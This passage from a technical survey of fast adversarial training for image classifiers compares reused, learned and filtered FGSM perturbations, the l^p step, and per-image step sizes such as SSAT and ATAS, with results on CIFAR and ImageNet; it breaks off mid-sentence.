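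Jia and colleagues tested FGSM-BP on full ImageNet with ResNet-50 in 2022. At 4/255, its accuracy under 50-step PGD was 34.93%, compared with 32.66% for RS-FGSM. At 8/255, its accuracy was 14.33%, while RS-FGSM's fell to zero. FGSM-BP took 63.7 hours to train, compared with 44.5 for RS-FGSM. This is the same 43% increase as on CIFAR-10, which suggests that these runs included the regularizer.

### Storage, crops and flips

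FGSM-BP stores only one batch of perturbations. FGSM-EP stores one for every training image, and with four bytes per number this takes

50,000 × 3,072 × 4 bytes ≈ 0.61 GB

on CIFAR-10. FGSM-MEP also stores the running sum, so it needs 1.23 GB. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and at 224 × 224 pixels each has 150,528 values:

1,281,167 × 150,528 × 4 bytes ≈ 771 GB,

or about 1.5 TB for FGSM-MEP. This is far more than a graphics card holds, and Jia and colleagues cite storage as the reason for using FGSM-BP on ImageNet. One byte per value would reduce the 771 GB to 193 GB, and storing only the sign would reduce it to 24 GB, but the coarser starting points might work less well. A program could also keep the perturbations in main memory or on disk and copy each batch as needed, which saves graphics memory but takes time.

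Data augmentation also makes it harder to reuse earlier perturbations. The usual CIFAR-10 recipe pads each image by 4 pixels on every side, cuts out a random 32 × 32 window and mirrors it half the time. With 81 possible windows, each mirrored or not, the chance of getting the same version of an image in two consecutive epochs is 1 in 162. Even when the mirroring is the same in both epochs, the content shifts by an average of about 3 pixels both horizontally and vertically. A perturbation stored by pixel position then no longer lines up with the edges and textures it was built to change.

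An implementation can realign the perturbation with the image by storing a perturbation for the whole padded image and recording the current crop window and flip. It crops and flips the stored perturbation in the same way as the image, runs the attack, reverses the flip and writes the result back into place. Values outside the window stay unchanged. Zheng and colleagues introduced this technique, called inverse data augmentation, in 2020 for an earlier method that reused perturbations between epochs. On CIFAR-10, storing the padded 40 × 40 version raises the memory for one set of perturbations from 0.61 to 0.96 GB. On ImageNet, random crops usually vary in size too, so the program would have to rescale the perturbation.

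The update formulas for FGSM-EP and FGSM-MEP treat the image as unchanged from epoch to epoch. If crops and flips misalign the earlier perturbation with the current image, FGSM-EP has a poorly aligned starting point, much as FGSM-BP does, which could explain why their results are so close. The results could also be close because alignment matters little. Training FGSM-EP with and without realigning the perturbation would show which explanation is right.

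### Shared and learned starting points

If the starting point doesn't have to match each image exactly, many images could share one. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that raises the loss on many different images. *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) uses such patterns to start FGSM, and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a controlled comparison of fast training methods, lists three variants, FGSM-UAP, FGSM-CUAP and FGSM-FUAP. Sharing patterns nearly eliminates the storage problem. One pattern for all of CIFAR-10 takes 12 kilobytes, and a separate pattern for each of its ten classes takes 123 kilobytes in total. On ImageNet, a separate pattern for each of the 1,000 classes would need only about 0.6 GB.

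A network can also generate the starting point afresh. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization*, trained a small three-layer generator for this purpose and called the method FGSM-SDI. It works in four stages:

1. Compute the sign of the loss gradient at the clean image.
2. Feed the image and these signs to the generator, which outputs a starting perturbation within the budget.
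3. Take an FGSM step from that point and clip the result.
4. Train the classifier on the perturbed image.

The generator updates its weights once every 20 classifier updates to raise the classifier's loss on the finished perturbation. It needs no perturbation from an earlier epoch, so crops and flips cause no problems and storage does not grow with the dataset. However, each attack needs two gradients, and training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 83 minutes, compared with 51 for RS-FGSM.

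The generator needs both the image and the gradient signs as input. In the ablation at ε = 8/255, the version given only the image ended at 0.00% under AutoAttack. The version given only the gradient signs reached 44.26%, about the same as PGD-2 training (44.47%), which also uses two gradients. With both inputs, the best checkpoint reached about 48.5%.

This suggests that the generator learns something beyond an ordinary first gradient step. The comparison with PGD-2 may overstate the generator's advantage, though, because PGD-2 used steps of only ε/2, so a pixel reached the edge of the budget only when both steps moved it in the same direction. In the 2022 experiments, FGSM-MEP was half a point more robust than FGSM-SDI under AutoAttack and trained in 73 minutes, but FGSM-SDI's clean accuracy was 3 points higher.

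### Combining old and new perturbations

A reused starting point does not guarantee stability. In *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2024), Wang, Wang and colleagues trained WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 ten times with each method. FGSM and RS-FGSM collapsed in all ten runs, GradAlign in nine and FGSM-MEP in six. Their method, FGSM-PCO, did not collapse in any run. If FGSM-PCO and FGSM-MEP had the same risk of collapse, a difference this large would occur by chance in about one in a hundred such comparisons.

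FGSM-PCO starts from the attacked image of the previous epoch, x_old, and computes the gradient sign s there. It then forms two images. One is x_old itself, and the other adds a double-length step, x_old + 2ε · s. The network trains on a mixture of the two,

x_train = p · x_old + (1 − p) · (x_old + 2ε · s),

where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class after an ordinary step of size ε. Collecting the terms gives

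x_train = x_old + 2(1 − p)ε · s,

so the mixture is the same as an FGSM step whose length depends on the image. At p = 0.5, the step has the usual length ε. If the new attack fails and p approaches 1, the step shrinks towards zero and the network trains on the old attacked image, which may still be harmful. (ATAS, another method that reuses perturbations, also gives each image its own step size.)

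This fallback lasts only one epoch, because the newly attacked image then replaces x_old. If the network has not recovered by then, the next starting points come from the failed attack. Recovery within an epoch is plausible, since Li and colleagues' networks recovered quickly when they had only just collapsed. Wang and colleagues switched two collapsed runs to FGSM-PCO, an FGSM run at epoch 16 and an FGSM-MEP run on Tiny ImageNet at epoch 50, and both regained robustness.

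FGSM-PCO also adds a penalty to the loss for inconsistent predictions on the old, new and mixed images. (The printed formula subtracts one of the penalty's two terms, which would reward a difference.) On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, mixing in a fixed ratio without the penalty caused accuracy under 10-step PGD to fall from 39.91% at the best checkpoint to 10.18% at the end. Letting p set the ratio kept accuracy at 50.57%, and adding the penalty raised it to 56.12%. The adaptive mixture can therefore prevent collapse without the penalty, but the penalty adds several points of robustness, as with FGSM-MEP.

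FGSM-PCO has little advantage over FGSM-MEP when FGSM-MEP does not collapse. On CIFAR-10, FGSM-PCO scored 55.67% under 50-step PGD and 48.04% under AutoAttack, compared with 54.29% and 48.23% for FGSM-MEP. FGSM-PCO stores no running sum, and Wang and colleagues report that it needs two-thirds of FGSM-MEP's memory. On CIFAR-100 with the wide network, FGSM-PCO's best checkpoint reached 24.96% under AutoAttack, below the 27.64% of PGD training, but training took 421 minutes instead of 1,397.

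Wang and colleagues' reruns also show how much the stability of the 2022 methods depends on the training setup. FGSM-EP's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 45.66% to 25.16% late in their CIFAR-10 run, but Jia and colleagues saw it drop by only about one point. On Tiny ImageNet, FGSM-MEP ended at 1.36% accuracy under 50-step PGD in Wang and colleagues' run, where the learning rate rose to 0.2 and then fell. It ended at 21.60% in Jia and colleagues' experiments, which held the rate at 0.1 for the first 100 epochs.

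## Should small gradient entries count in the attack?

Reusing perturbations gives less weight to pixels whose gradient sign keeps changing, but only over several epochs, while other methods identify unreliable pixels within a single attack. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so an entry of 0.000001 moves its pixel as far as an entry of 1. If the loss is linear, the smaller entry's move raises it a million times less. The sign of such a small entry is also unreliable, because a slight change in the image or the weights can flip it and switch the pixel's perturbation from +ε to −ε, a change of 16 brightness levels at the usual budget of 8/255.

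In *ZeroGrad*, Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) argue that these jumps cause catastrophic overfitting. Robust networks tend to have many gradient entries close to zero, which would explain why the collapse comes late in training. The paper proposes two remedies, ZeroGrad and MultiGrad.

### ZeroGrad and MultiGrad, step by step

ZeroGrad builds the perturbation for each image as follows:

1. Draw a random start for every pixel, uniformly between −ε and ε.
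2. Compute the loss gradient at that point.
3. Set the smallest entries to zero, judged by absolute value. The quantile q is the share of entries to drop, for example 35%.
4. Move each pixel by α along the sign of its gradient entry. The sign of zero is zero, so the dropped pixels stay where they are.
5. Clip the result to the interval from −ε to ε.

The table shows the attack on six pixels in units of 1/255, with ε = 8, α = 2ε = 16 and q = 1/3. The "sign step" column shows the same attack without step 3.

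| Gradient entry | Random start | Sign step | ZeroGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +3 | +8 | +8 |
| −0.3 | −5 | −8 | −8 |
| 0.000001 | +2 | +8 | +2 |
| −0.02 | +7 | −8 | −8 |
| 0.15 | −1 | +8 | +8 |
| −0.0005 | −6 | −8 | −6 |

If the loss were linear, the sign step would raise it by 10.164 and ZeroGrad would raise it by 10.163, so dropping two of the six entries barely weakens the attack. In general, if the dropped pixels do not move, the increase in loss shrinks by at most ε·d·q·t, where d is the number of pixel values and t is the size below which entries count as small.

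In this example, the dropped pixels keep their random starting noise. Golgooni and colleagues' algorithm does the same, although the formula in their text sets the perturbation of those pixels to zero. The perturbation sizes they report fit the algorithm. With q = 0.35, they measured an average change per pixel of 6.5 levels, and the expected value is 6.6 with the noise and 5.2 without it.

MultiGrad is based on the observation that a small entry can still have a stable sign. It computes the gradient at several random points within the budget, usually three, and keeps only the entries that have the same sign at all of them. It moves the corresponding pixels by ε from the clean image and leaves the others unchanged. In the example above, MultiGrad would keep the entry of −0.0005 if it were negative at all three points. With three points, an entry with a completely random sign still passes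 one time in four. More points would remove more of these entries, but using two, four or five points instead changed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than half a percentage point.

Because of its extra passes, MultiGrad took 43.9 minutes to train on one graphics card, compared with 22.5 for RS-FGSM and 22.6 for ZeroGrad. Its three gradients do not depend on each other, so several cards can compute them in parallel. This shortens training without reducing the total computation.

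### Do small entries cause the collapse?

Golgooni and colleagues support their explanation with a mathematical argument. As the weights change, the FGSM perturbation stays constant until some gradient entry crosses zero, where the perturbation jumps and its derivative with respect to the weights is infinite. They conclude that a network close to a minimum of the training loss can receive a huge weight update.

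The conclusion doesn't follow for ordinary single-step training, which treats the perturbed image as fixed when it updates the weights, so the infinite derivative never enters the update. That derivative appears only in the condition for a minimum of the full min-max problem, and the argument does not show that training reaches a point where that condition matters.

The experimental evidence is better. In an RS-FGSM run with α = 2ε, Golgooni and colleagues found that the weights of three convolution kernels changed sharply in the epoch of the collapse. The perturbations of a fixed batch also changed far more than usual between epochs. When they dropped the smallest 35% of gradient entries, neither the jump in the perturbations nor the collapse occurred.

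This experiment shows that dropping entries can prevent the collapse, but the benefit could come from removing small gradient entries or from keeping the starting noise in those pixels. At a step of 2ε, clipping removes all of RS-FGSM's starting noise, but ZeroGrad keeps the noise in pixels whose entries it drops. Dropping a random 35% of the entries would be a useful control.

Another measurement shows more directly that small entries are unreliable. Golgooni and colleagues compared the signs of the FGSM and PGD-10 perturbations in an FGSM-trained network, one epoch before and one epoch after its collapse. They did the same for ZeroGrad with q = 0.4. Since both of their figures are shares of all pixel values, subtracting one from the other gives a separate error rate for the small entries:

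| Gradient entries | Sign differs from PGD-10, before collapse | After collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest 40% | 28% | 50% |
| Largest 60% | 11% | 48% |

Before the collapse, small entries pointed the wrong way more than twice as often as large ones. Afterwards, large entries were also barely more accurate than chance. Dropping small entries may therefore help prevent collapse, but it would not restore a useful attack once the network has collapsed.

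MultiGrad's low disagreement with PGD-10 may only mean that it kept few gradient entries. The disagreement rose only from 11.48% to 12.82% of pixel values, which Golgooni and colleagues take as a sign that MultiGrad still resembled PGD. But if the gradient signs at the three points had become unrelated, MultiGrad would keep a quarter of the entries and half of those would disagree with PGD, which is 12.5% of all pixel values.

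Golgooni and colleagues also considered whether their methods work by shrinking the perturbation. RS-FGSM with α = ε changed each pixel by 6.0 levels on average, less than ZeroGrad's 6.5, but reached only 45.44% robust accuracy. No other step size brought RS-FGSM's robust accuracy close to that of their methods. Smaller perturbations alone therefore don't explain the improvement.

One experiment tested the role of large weight updates by limiting the size of the weight gradients in RS-FGSM training with α = 2ε. A strict limit kept all three runs stable at about 45% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was only 69%. With a looser limit, the best run reached 48.51% robust accuracy, but the average was 31.11% because training sometimes collapsed. Large updates seem to contribute to the collapse, but a limit loose enough for good clean accuracy did not reliably prevent it.

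### Results, and the choice of quantile

The next table gives Golgooni and colleagues' results at ε = 8/255 with PreAct ResNet-18, averaged over two seeds. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-50-10, both in per cent. RS-FGSM uses a different step size on each dataset, and the SVHN figures come from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Minutes, CIFAR-10 |
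|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 84.32 / 45.10 | 56.94 / 23.78 | 92.25 / 38.73 | 22.5 |
| ZeroGrad | 81.61 / 47.55 | 53.70 / 25.08 | 88.36 / 39.42 | 22.6 |
| MultiGrad | 81.38 / 47.85 | 53.32 / 25.31 | 90.25 / 43.66 | 43.9 |
| GradAlign | 81.00 / 47.58 | 51.92 / 24.52 | 92.36 / 42.08 | 87.9 |
| PGD-2 | 82.15 / 48.43 | 52.45 / 26.72 | 92.68 / 47.28 | 33.8 |
| PGD-10 | 81.88 / 50.04 | 51.29 / 26.79 | 91.92 / 52.08 | 124.2 |

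On the two CIFAR datasets, ZeroGrad is about as robust as GradAlign and trains in a quarter of the time. MultiGrad is harder to recommend because PGD-2 is more robust on all three datasets and takes less time on a single GPU, although PGD-2 collapses at larger perturbation budgets.

On SVHN, ZeroGrad's accuracy falls to 30.07% under AutoAttack, compared with 38.20% for MultiGrad, a gap about twice as large as under PGD. ZeroGrad's robust accuracy on this dataset also declined during training, so Golgooni and colleagues used validation images to choose the checkpoint.

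The quantile has to be large enough to prevent the collapse, but a larger one than necessary reduces robustness. On CIFAR-10, raising q from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered robust accuracy from 48.00% to 45.98%. The smallest safe value depends on the setting:

- On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, q = 0.35 was enough for 52 epochs, but 102 epochs needed about 0.45.
- The larger WideResNet-34 needed 0.45 on CIFAR-10.
- CIFAR-100 needed 0.45 and SVHN 0.7. Golgooni and colleagues suspect that SVHN needs more because much of each photograph is background with tiny gradients.
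- On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, they used q = 0.6 and also cut the step to 1.5ε.

They suggest finding q during training. The program starts with a small q, and after a collapse it returns to the last good checkpoint and continues with a larger q. On CIFAR-10, raising q from 0.25 to 0.45 this way allowed 100 epochs without a lasting collapse, but the best robust accuracy was 42.27%, about 5 points below that of an ordinary 30-epoch run with q = 0.35.

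At a budget of 16/255, neither ZeroGrad nor MultiGrad did well. ZeroGrad reached 19.29% robust accuracy, compared with 16.73% for RS-FGSM with a shortened step and a published 28.88% for GradAlign. MultiGrad collapsed at its usual step size. Using ZeroGrad's filter in both steps of PGD-2 prevented the collapses that sometimes occur at this budget and raised robust accuracy to about 28%.

De Jorge and colleagues confirmed this pattern in an independent comparison. For each dataset and budget, they chose the quantile that gave the highest robust accuracy. With this tuning, ZeroGrad consistently avoided the collapse, but it was less robust than N-FGSM and GradAlign, especially at large budgets. MultiGrad still collapsed in some settings despite its extra computation.

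A likely reason for ZeroGrad's weakness is that a large budget needs a large quantile, which also removes reliable gradient entries and weakens the attack. Consistent with this explanation, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, measured 75.43% clean and 14.66% robust accuracy for ZeroGrad with the wide network WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, compared with 56.75% and 25.11% for N-FGSM.

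### A graded version: the l^p step

ZeroGrad either drops an entry or gives it the full step. Mehouachi and Jabari let the step grow gradually with the size of the entry. They get this from a different limit on the perturbation. The usual budget limits each pixel separately, while an l^p budget limits a sum over all pixels:

|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δ_d|^p ≤ ε^p.

As p grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and the limit approaches the usual one. At p = 2, the limit applies to the perturbation's Euclidean length.

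On a linear loss with gradient g, the best attack maximizes Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ under this limit. At the maximum, a small change to any pixel must raise the loss and the sum above in the same proportion. The derivative of |δᵢ|^p is proportional to |δᵢ|^(p−1), so |gᵢ| must be proportional to |δᵢ|^(p−1). Solving for δᵢ and scaling the result to use the whole budget gives

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · |gᵢ|^r / ( Σⱼ |gⱼ|^(1+r) )^(1/p), with r = 1/(p − 1).

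At p = 2, r is 1 and the step is proportional to the gradient. As p goes to infinity, r goes to 0, so every non-zero entry raised to the power r becomes 1 and the formula gives the FGSM step. The table shows the steps for the six entries from the earlier example, with ε = 8 and no starting noise.

| Gradient entry | p = ∞ (FGSM) | p = 32 | p = 4 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
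| −0.3 | −8.0 | −7.6 | −5.3 | −2.8 |
| 0.000001 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| −0.02 | −8.0 | −7.0 | −2.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.15 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| −0.0005 | −8.0 | −6.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 |

At p = 32, the tiny third entry still moves its pixel by 5.1 levels, so the filter is much milder than ZeroGrad's. But when an entry changes sign, its perturbation passes through zero without a jump, although the change is very steep at large p.

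A lower p also weakens the attack. If all 3,072 gradient entries for a CIFAR-10 image have the same size, each pixel value moves by 0.78ε at p = 32, by 0.61ε at p = 16 and by only 0.02ε at p = 2. Comparisons between values of p therefore reflect differences in the perturbation's size as well as its shape.

The same problem affects the observation that led Mehouachi and Jabari to this method. They saw a collapse with the usual budget of 8/255 per pixel but none with an l² budget of 32/255. The full FGSM perturbation at 8/255 has an l² length of about 443/255, nearly 14 times the l² budget. The l² run may have been stable only because its perturbations were much smaller.

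On CIFAR-10, robustness was best with p fixed at about 16 to 32, and higher values eventually led to collapse. The best value differed between datasets, so Mehouachi and Jabari looked for a way to choose p from the gradient.

### Choosing p from the participation ratio

In physics, the participation ratio measures how many sites an electron is spread over. Mehouachi and Jabari adapt it to count how many entries contribute substantially to a gradient:

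PR₁ = (Σᵢ |gᵢ|)² / Σᵢ gᵢ².

PR₁ is 1 if only one entry is non-zero and d if all entries have the same size. For the six entries above, it is about 2.1 because the two largest entries make up most of the gradient.

The participation ratio also determines the angle θ between the gradient and the FGSM step, since cos θ = √(PR₁/d). A concentrated gradient has a low PR₁, so θ is large. In the example, it is about 53 degrees. Mehouachi and Jabari propose that collapse occurs when the gradient is concentrated and the budget makes every pixel move by the full ε. Lowering p reduces θ.

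Their rule chooses p so that the angle shrinks by a fraction β, which they set by hand. An approximation for large p gives

1/(p − 1) = [ cos((1 − β)θ) / cos θ − 1 ] / ΔH.

ΔH is the entropy gap, a second measure of how unequal the entries are. If ρᵢ = |gᵢ| / Σⱼ |gⱼ| is the share of entry i in the total, then

ΔH = Σᵢ ρᵢ log ρᵢ − (1/d) Σᵢ log ρᵢ.

The gap is zero when all shares are equal. For a gradient with normally distributed entries, θ is about 37 degrees and ΔH is log 2, so the rule gives p ≈ 140 at β = 0.01, p ≈ 37 at β = 0.04 and p ≈ 16 at β = 0.1. The method therefore requires choosing β instead of p, although p can then adapt during training.

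The evidence for the proposed cause is still correlational. PR₁ fell sharply as training collapsed, but the distorted loss surface could have caused that fall. In the supplement to the latest version of their paper, Mehouachi and Jabari report that their measures rose, dropped and partly recovered, and say that this pattern needs more experiments.

The main text explains the benefit of noise by saying that weak noise added to the gradient can raise PR₁. According to the revised proof in the supplement, noise smaller than every gradient entry slightly lowers the expected ratio, while noise larger than many small entries can raise it. The proof concerns noise in the gradient, whereas N-FGSM adds noise to the image.

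### What the l^p step achieves with and without noise

Mehouachi and Jabari claim robust performance without noise or regularization in the abstract of *Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, listed by NeurIPS in 2025. The main experiments in the longer paper do use the l^p step alone. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10, training with this step reached 51.31% accuracy under PGD-50-10 at 8/255 and 37.16% at 16/255, compared with 49.51% and 25.11% for N-FGSM.

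This advantage is much smaller under AutoAttack. At 16/255, the l^p step scored 25.89% and N-FGSM 22.50%, which reduced the lead from 12 points to 3.4. At 8/255, the lead was only 0.8 points.

On ImageNet at 6/255, training with the l^p step gave 19.79% accuracy under PGD-50-10, and N-FGSM gave 17.12%. Mehouachi and Jabari took the N-FGSM figure from de Jorge and colleagues instead of training that model themselves, so differences in training setup could explain part of the gap.

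The latest version, from 2026, adds a test under the shared protocol of *FastAT Benchmark*, with ResNet-18, 100 epochs and ε = 8/255. Although the paper has "noiseless" in its title, its strongest variant in this test starts from uniform noise as wide as the budget, takes the l^p step from there and does not clip the result back into the budget. It also uses a regularizer, the kind of output penalty that Jia and colleagues added to FGSM-MEP.

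The table shows CIFAR-10 results averaged over three seeds. The FGSM row is the benchmark's published result, and training times are relative to FGSM.

| Training method | Clean | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17 | 42.49 | 37.28 | 1.00 |
| l^p step alone | 82.18 | 51.97 | 46.77 | 1.02 |
| l^p step, noise and penalty | 78.23 | 56.12 | 49.62 | 1.42 |
| Sign step, noise and penalty | 71.14 | 52.54 | 45.96 | 1.40 |

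The l^p step alone is 9.5 points more robust than FGSM under AutoAttack and takes almost no extra time. It did not collapse on CIFAR-10 with β = 0.04. With the same β on CIFAR-100, it collapsed late in training, after the checkpoint used for testing. Mehouachi and Jabari recommend a larger β for CIFAR-100. With noise and the penalty, all three CIFAR-100 runs were stable.

The last row of the table is a control that replaces the l^p step with the ordinary sign step. One of its three runs collapsed at epoch 37, when validation accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 47% to 16%. The best checkpoint from that run scored 39.21% under AutoAttack, which lowers the control's average. The other two runs reached 49.34%, 0.3 points below the l^p version. When training is stable, then, the l^p step adds almost no robustness beyond what the noise and the penalty provide.

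The l^p version may be more stable, and its clean accuracy was about 3 points higher than in the two stable control runs. Three seeds are too few to establish that it is more stable. If it also had a one-in-three risk of collapse, three stable runs in a row would still happen about 30% of the time. The higher clean accuracy could come from a smaller perturbation. If the gradient entries are normally distributed, a typical pixel moves about 20% less at β = 0.04 than with the sign step. A control with a sign step shortened by the same amount would show whether giving small entries less weight helps, or whether the whole step was too long.

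## Should each image have its own step size?

The l^p step may help partly because it is shorter, which would mean that step size itself matters. Most of the methods described so far use one step size for all images. It has to be large enough for a strong attack but small enough to avoid catastrophic overfitting, and the safe size may differ between images. Several methods therefore choose a step size for each image.

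### What happens when a fixed step gets longer

In Wong and colleagues' RS-FGSM runs at a budget of 8/255, a slightly longer step improved robustness, but doubling the step caused a collapse. Clipping helps to explain the initial gain. From a uniform random start, a step of size α moves a fraction α/(2ε) of the pixels to the edge of the budget, where clipping keeps them, if the gradient signs don't depend on the noise. The other pixels stop short of the edge because the noise and the step partly cancel, and a longer step leaves fewer of them.

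In *Avoiding catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training with adaptive similarity step size*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured how much this weakens the attack on a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, an established multi-step method. The table combines their measurements with the results Wong and colleagues got after training with each attack. The shares of pixels and the average change at 16/255 come from the calculation above.

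| Training attack | Pixels at the edge | Average change per pixel | Attack success on the TRADES model | PGD-50-10 accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM, step 8/255 | 50% | 6.0/255 | 42.36% | 44.01% |
| RS-FGSM, step 10/255 | 62.5% | 6.875/255 | 45.10% | 46.06% |
| RS-FGSM, step 16/255 | 100% | 8.0/255 | – | 0.00% |
| FGSM, step 8/255 | 100% | 8.0/255 | 48.48% | 0.00% |

FGSM is the strongest attack measured on the fixed model, yet training with it fails. Both runs that collapsed used only perturbations at the edge of the budget, and Wong and colleagues think the network overfits to this restricted set. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) similarly suggest in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* that training may lower the loss near the edge while the loss further inside rises.

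The best fixed step is therefore close to the one that causes collapse, and the safe limit depends on the network. With the recommended step of 10/255, Huang and colleagues' RS-FGSM model reached 42.95% under AutoAttack with ResNet-18 but 0.00% with WideResNet-28-10. (SORA, the training method of Teymourian and colleagues, varies the step within one range that all images share.)

### Testing points along the attack direction

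Kim and colleagues attribute catastrophic overfitting to training only on full-length perturbations. They took the images that a network classifies correctly both without an attack and after a full FGSM step, and measured the share that it misclassifies somewhere in between, which they call distortion. They tested 100 points along the line for each image.

In a 200-epoch RS-FGSM run, distortion appeared at epoch 22, just as accuracy under PGD-7 fell. It disappeared around epoch 45 and the network regained its robustness, but both problems returned after epoch 72 and lasted for the rest of the run. Training with PGD-2 or TRADES produced no distortion. The close timing is a reason to try training on points between each clean image and its adversarial example, though it doesn't establish that distortion comes first.

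Later papers call their method SSAT or FGSM-CKPT. For each image x, it does the following:

1. Draw a random start within the budget, compute the gradient there and take a step of 1.25ε. Call the total perturbation δ.
2. Divide the line from x to x + δ into m equal parts and classify the image at x + δ/m, x + 2δ/m and so on up to x + δ.
3. Train on the nearest point that the network misclassifies. If it classifies all of them correctly, train on x + δ.

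If the network already misclassifies the randomly perturbed image from step 1, the method trains on the clean image instead. The table shows four cases with m = 3 and a perturbation whose largest change is 8 levels.

| Image | Random start | One third (2.7 levels) | Two thirds (5.3 levels) | Full (8 levels) | Training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | correct | wrong | wrong | two thirds |
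| B | correct | correct | correct | correct | full |
| C | correct | wrong | correct | correct | one third |
| D | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | clean image |

Image C has the distortion that Kim and colleagues describe, because the network resists the full perturbation but is vulnerable at one third of it. Ordinary single-step training would use the full perturbation and leave this weakness uncorrected, while SSAT trains on the image with one third of the perturbation.

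The extra points require only forward passes. If a forward and a backward pass each count as one unit, RS-FGSM needs 4 units per update, PGD-2 needs 6, and SSAT with three points needs 7. SSAT was still faster than PGD-2 in practice, probably because a program doesn't have to store intermediate results for the extra points and can process them in larger batches. The next table gives Kim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, for PreAct ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs with three seeds.

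| Training method | Clean | PGD-50-10 | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 84.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 |
| SSAT, three points | 87.7% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 3.9 |
| GradAlign | 83.9% | 31.7% | 30.9% | 13.6 |
| PGD-2 | 86.6% | 36.0% | 34.8% | 4.5 |
| PGD-7 | 84.4% | 40.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 |

SSAT avoids catastrophic overfitting and has the highest clean accuracy, but it is less robust than PGD-2, which takes only 15% longer to train. Adding a fourth test point changed almost nothing. On Tiny ImageNet, SSAT reached 7.8% accuracy under PGD-50 and PGD-2 reached 10.3%, and their training times were again similar.

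All the robust accuracies are well below those of the 30-epoch runs described earlier. Robust overfitting is the likely reason, since the SSAT network reached nearly 100% accuracy under PGD-7 on its training images.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the gradual growth of SSAT's average perturbation could by itself prevent the collapse. Early in training the network misclassifies most images, so SSAT mainly uses clean ones, and the average perturbation grows only as the network improves. They trained RS-FGSM with a budget that matched SSAT's average perturbation in every epoch, and it still collapsed, so a gradual increase that treats all images alike was not enough.

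### Where the test points fail

SSAT chooses a step size for each image, but it still collapsed at larger perturbation budgets when Huang and colleagues trained it for 30 epochs with its official code and three test points. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 37.06% at 8/255 to 0.03% at 12/255 and 0.00% at 16/255. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy fell from 29.81% at 4/255 to 1.09% at 8/255.

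One likely reason is that the points are too far apart. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's collapsed network, a step about 20% of the full length was especially harmful, and three equally spaced points would skip over it. The gaps grow with the budget, to more than 5 levels at 16/255. The points also all lie on one line, while PGD can find harmful perturbations in other directions.

The training recipe may matter too. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) reports that SSAT benefited from a larger training budget, whereas FGSM and RS-FGSM collapsed. Kim and colleagues started from a learning rate of 0.01, while the stepwise schedule that Huang and colleagues considered for every method starts at 0.1. Neither comparison varied the learning rate separately, so its role is uncertain.

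Huang and colleagues also found SSAT much slower than Kim and colleagues did, with training taking 0.61 hours compared with 0.22 for RS-FGSM. Some of that difference may come from the code, because Huang and colleagues ran RS-FGSM with code from Wong and colleagues, who sped up training with lower-precision arithmetic.

### Why shorter perturbations favour clean accuracy

SSAT's high clean accuracy has a simple explanation if the loss is close to linear. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the clean image, and let the training perturbation be a fraction k of the full FGSM step. The training loss is then

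L(x + kδ) = L(x) + kε · Σⱼ|gⱼ|.

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second penalizes sensitivity to the attack. At k = 1/3, the penalty has a third of its full weight, so the network can fit the clean images more closely and keep larger gradients. An attacker who uses the whole budget still raises the loss by ε · Σⱼ|gⱼ|, which is now larger because the gradients are larger. For an image like D in the example, k is 0, so there is no penalty.

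Huang and colleagues' results at 8/255 fit this account. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, neither SSAT nor RS-FGSM collapsed. SSAT was 4.8 points more accurate than RS-FGSM on clean images but 7.4 points less robust under PGD-50 and 5.9 points less under AutoAttack. But the formula describes a trade-off for a single image. A network has limited capacity, so easing the attack on some images can in principle improve its robustness on others.

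### ATAS: shorter steps for larger gradients

To find the images that set off the collapse, Huang and colleagues first trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using RS-FGSM with a step size of 10/255, and this run did not collapse. They measured the length of each image's loss gradient at its random start, averaged it over the 30 epochs, and ranked the images by that average.

They then trained a new network with a step of 14/255 to provoke a collapse. The loss surface became distorted first for the 10% of images with the largest gradient norms, whose loss peaked in the middle of the budget. The surface was less distorted at the same moment for the 10% with the smallest norms.

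In a second experiment, they trained separate networks on only the 20%, 30% or 40% of images with the smallest norms, or on the same percentages of images with the largest norms. All networks received the same number of updates. None collapsed at a step size of 10/255. At larger step sizes, the networks trained on large-norm images collapsed first. The pattern was the same for ATTA, a method by Zheng and colleagues that starts each attack from the image's perturbation in the previous epoch.

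These experiments are fairly good evidence that some images tolerate longer steps than others. They don't isolate the gradient norm as the cause, because the norm also reflects how hard an image is to classify. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident in the correct class, so images with large norms tend to be ones the network gets wrong or is unsure about.

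ATAS, short for adversarial training with adaptive step size, gives these images a shorter step. In every epoch it computes the gradient g at the image plus its stored perturbation, and then updates three quantities:
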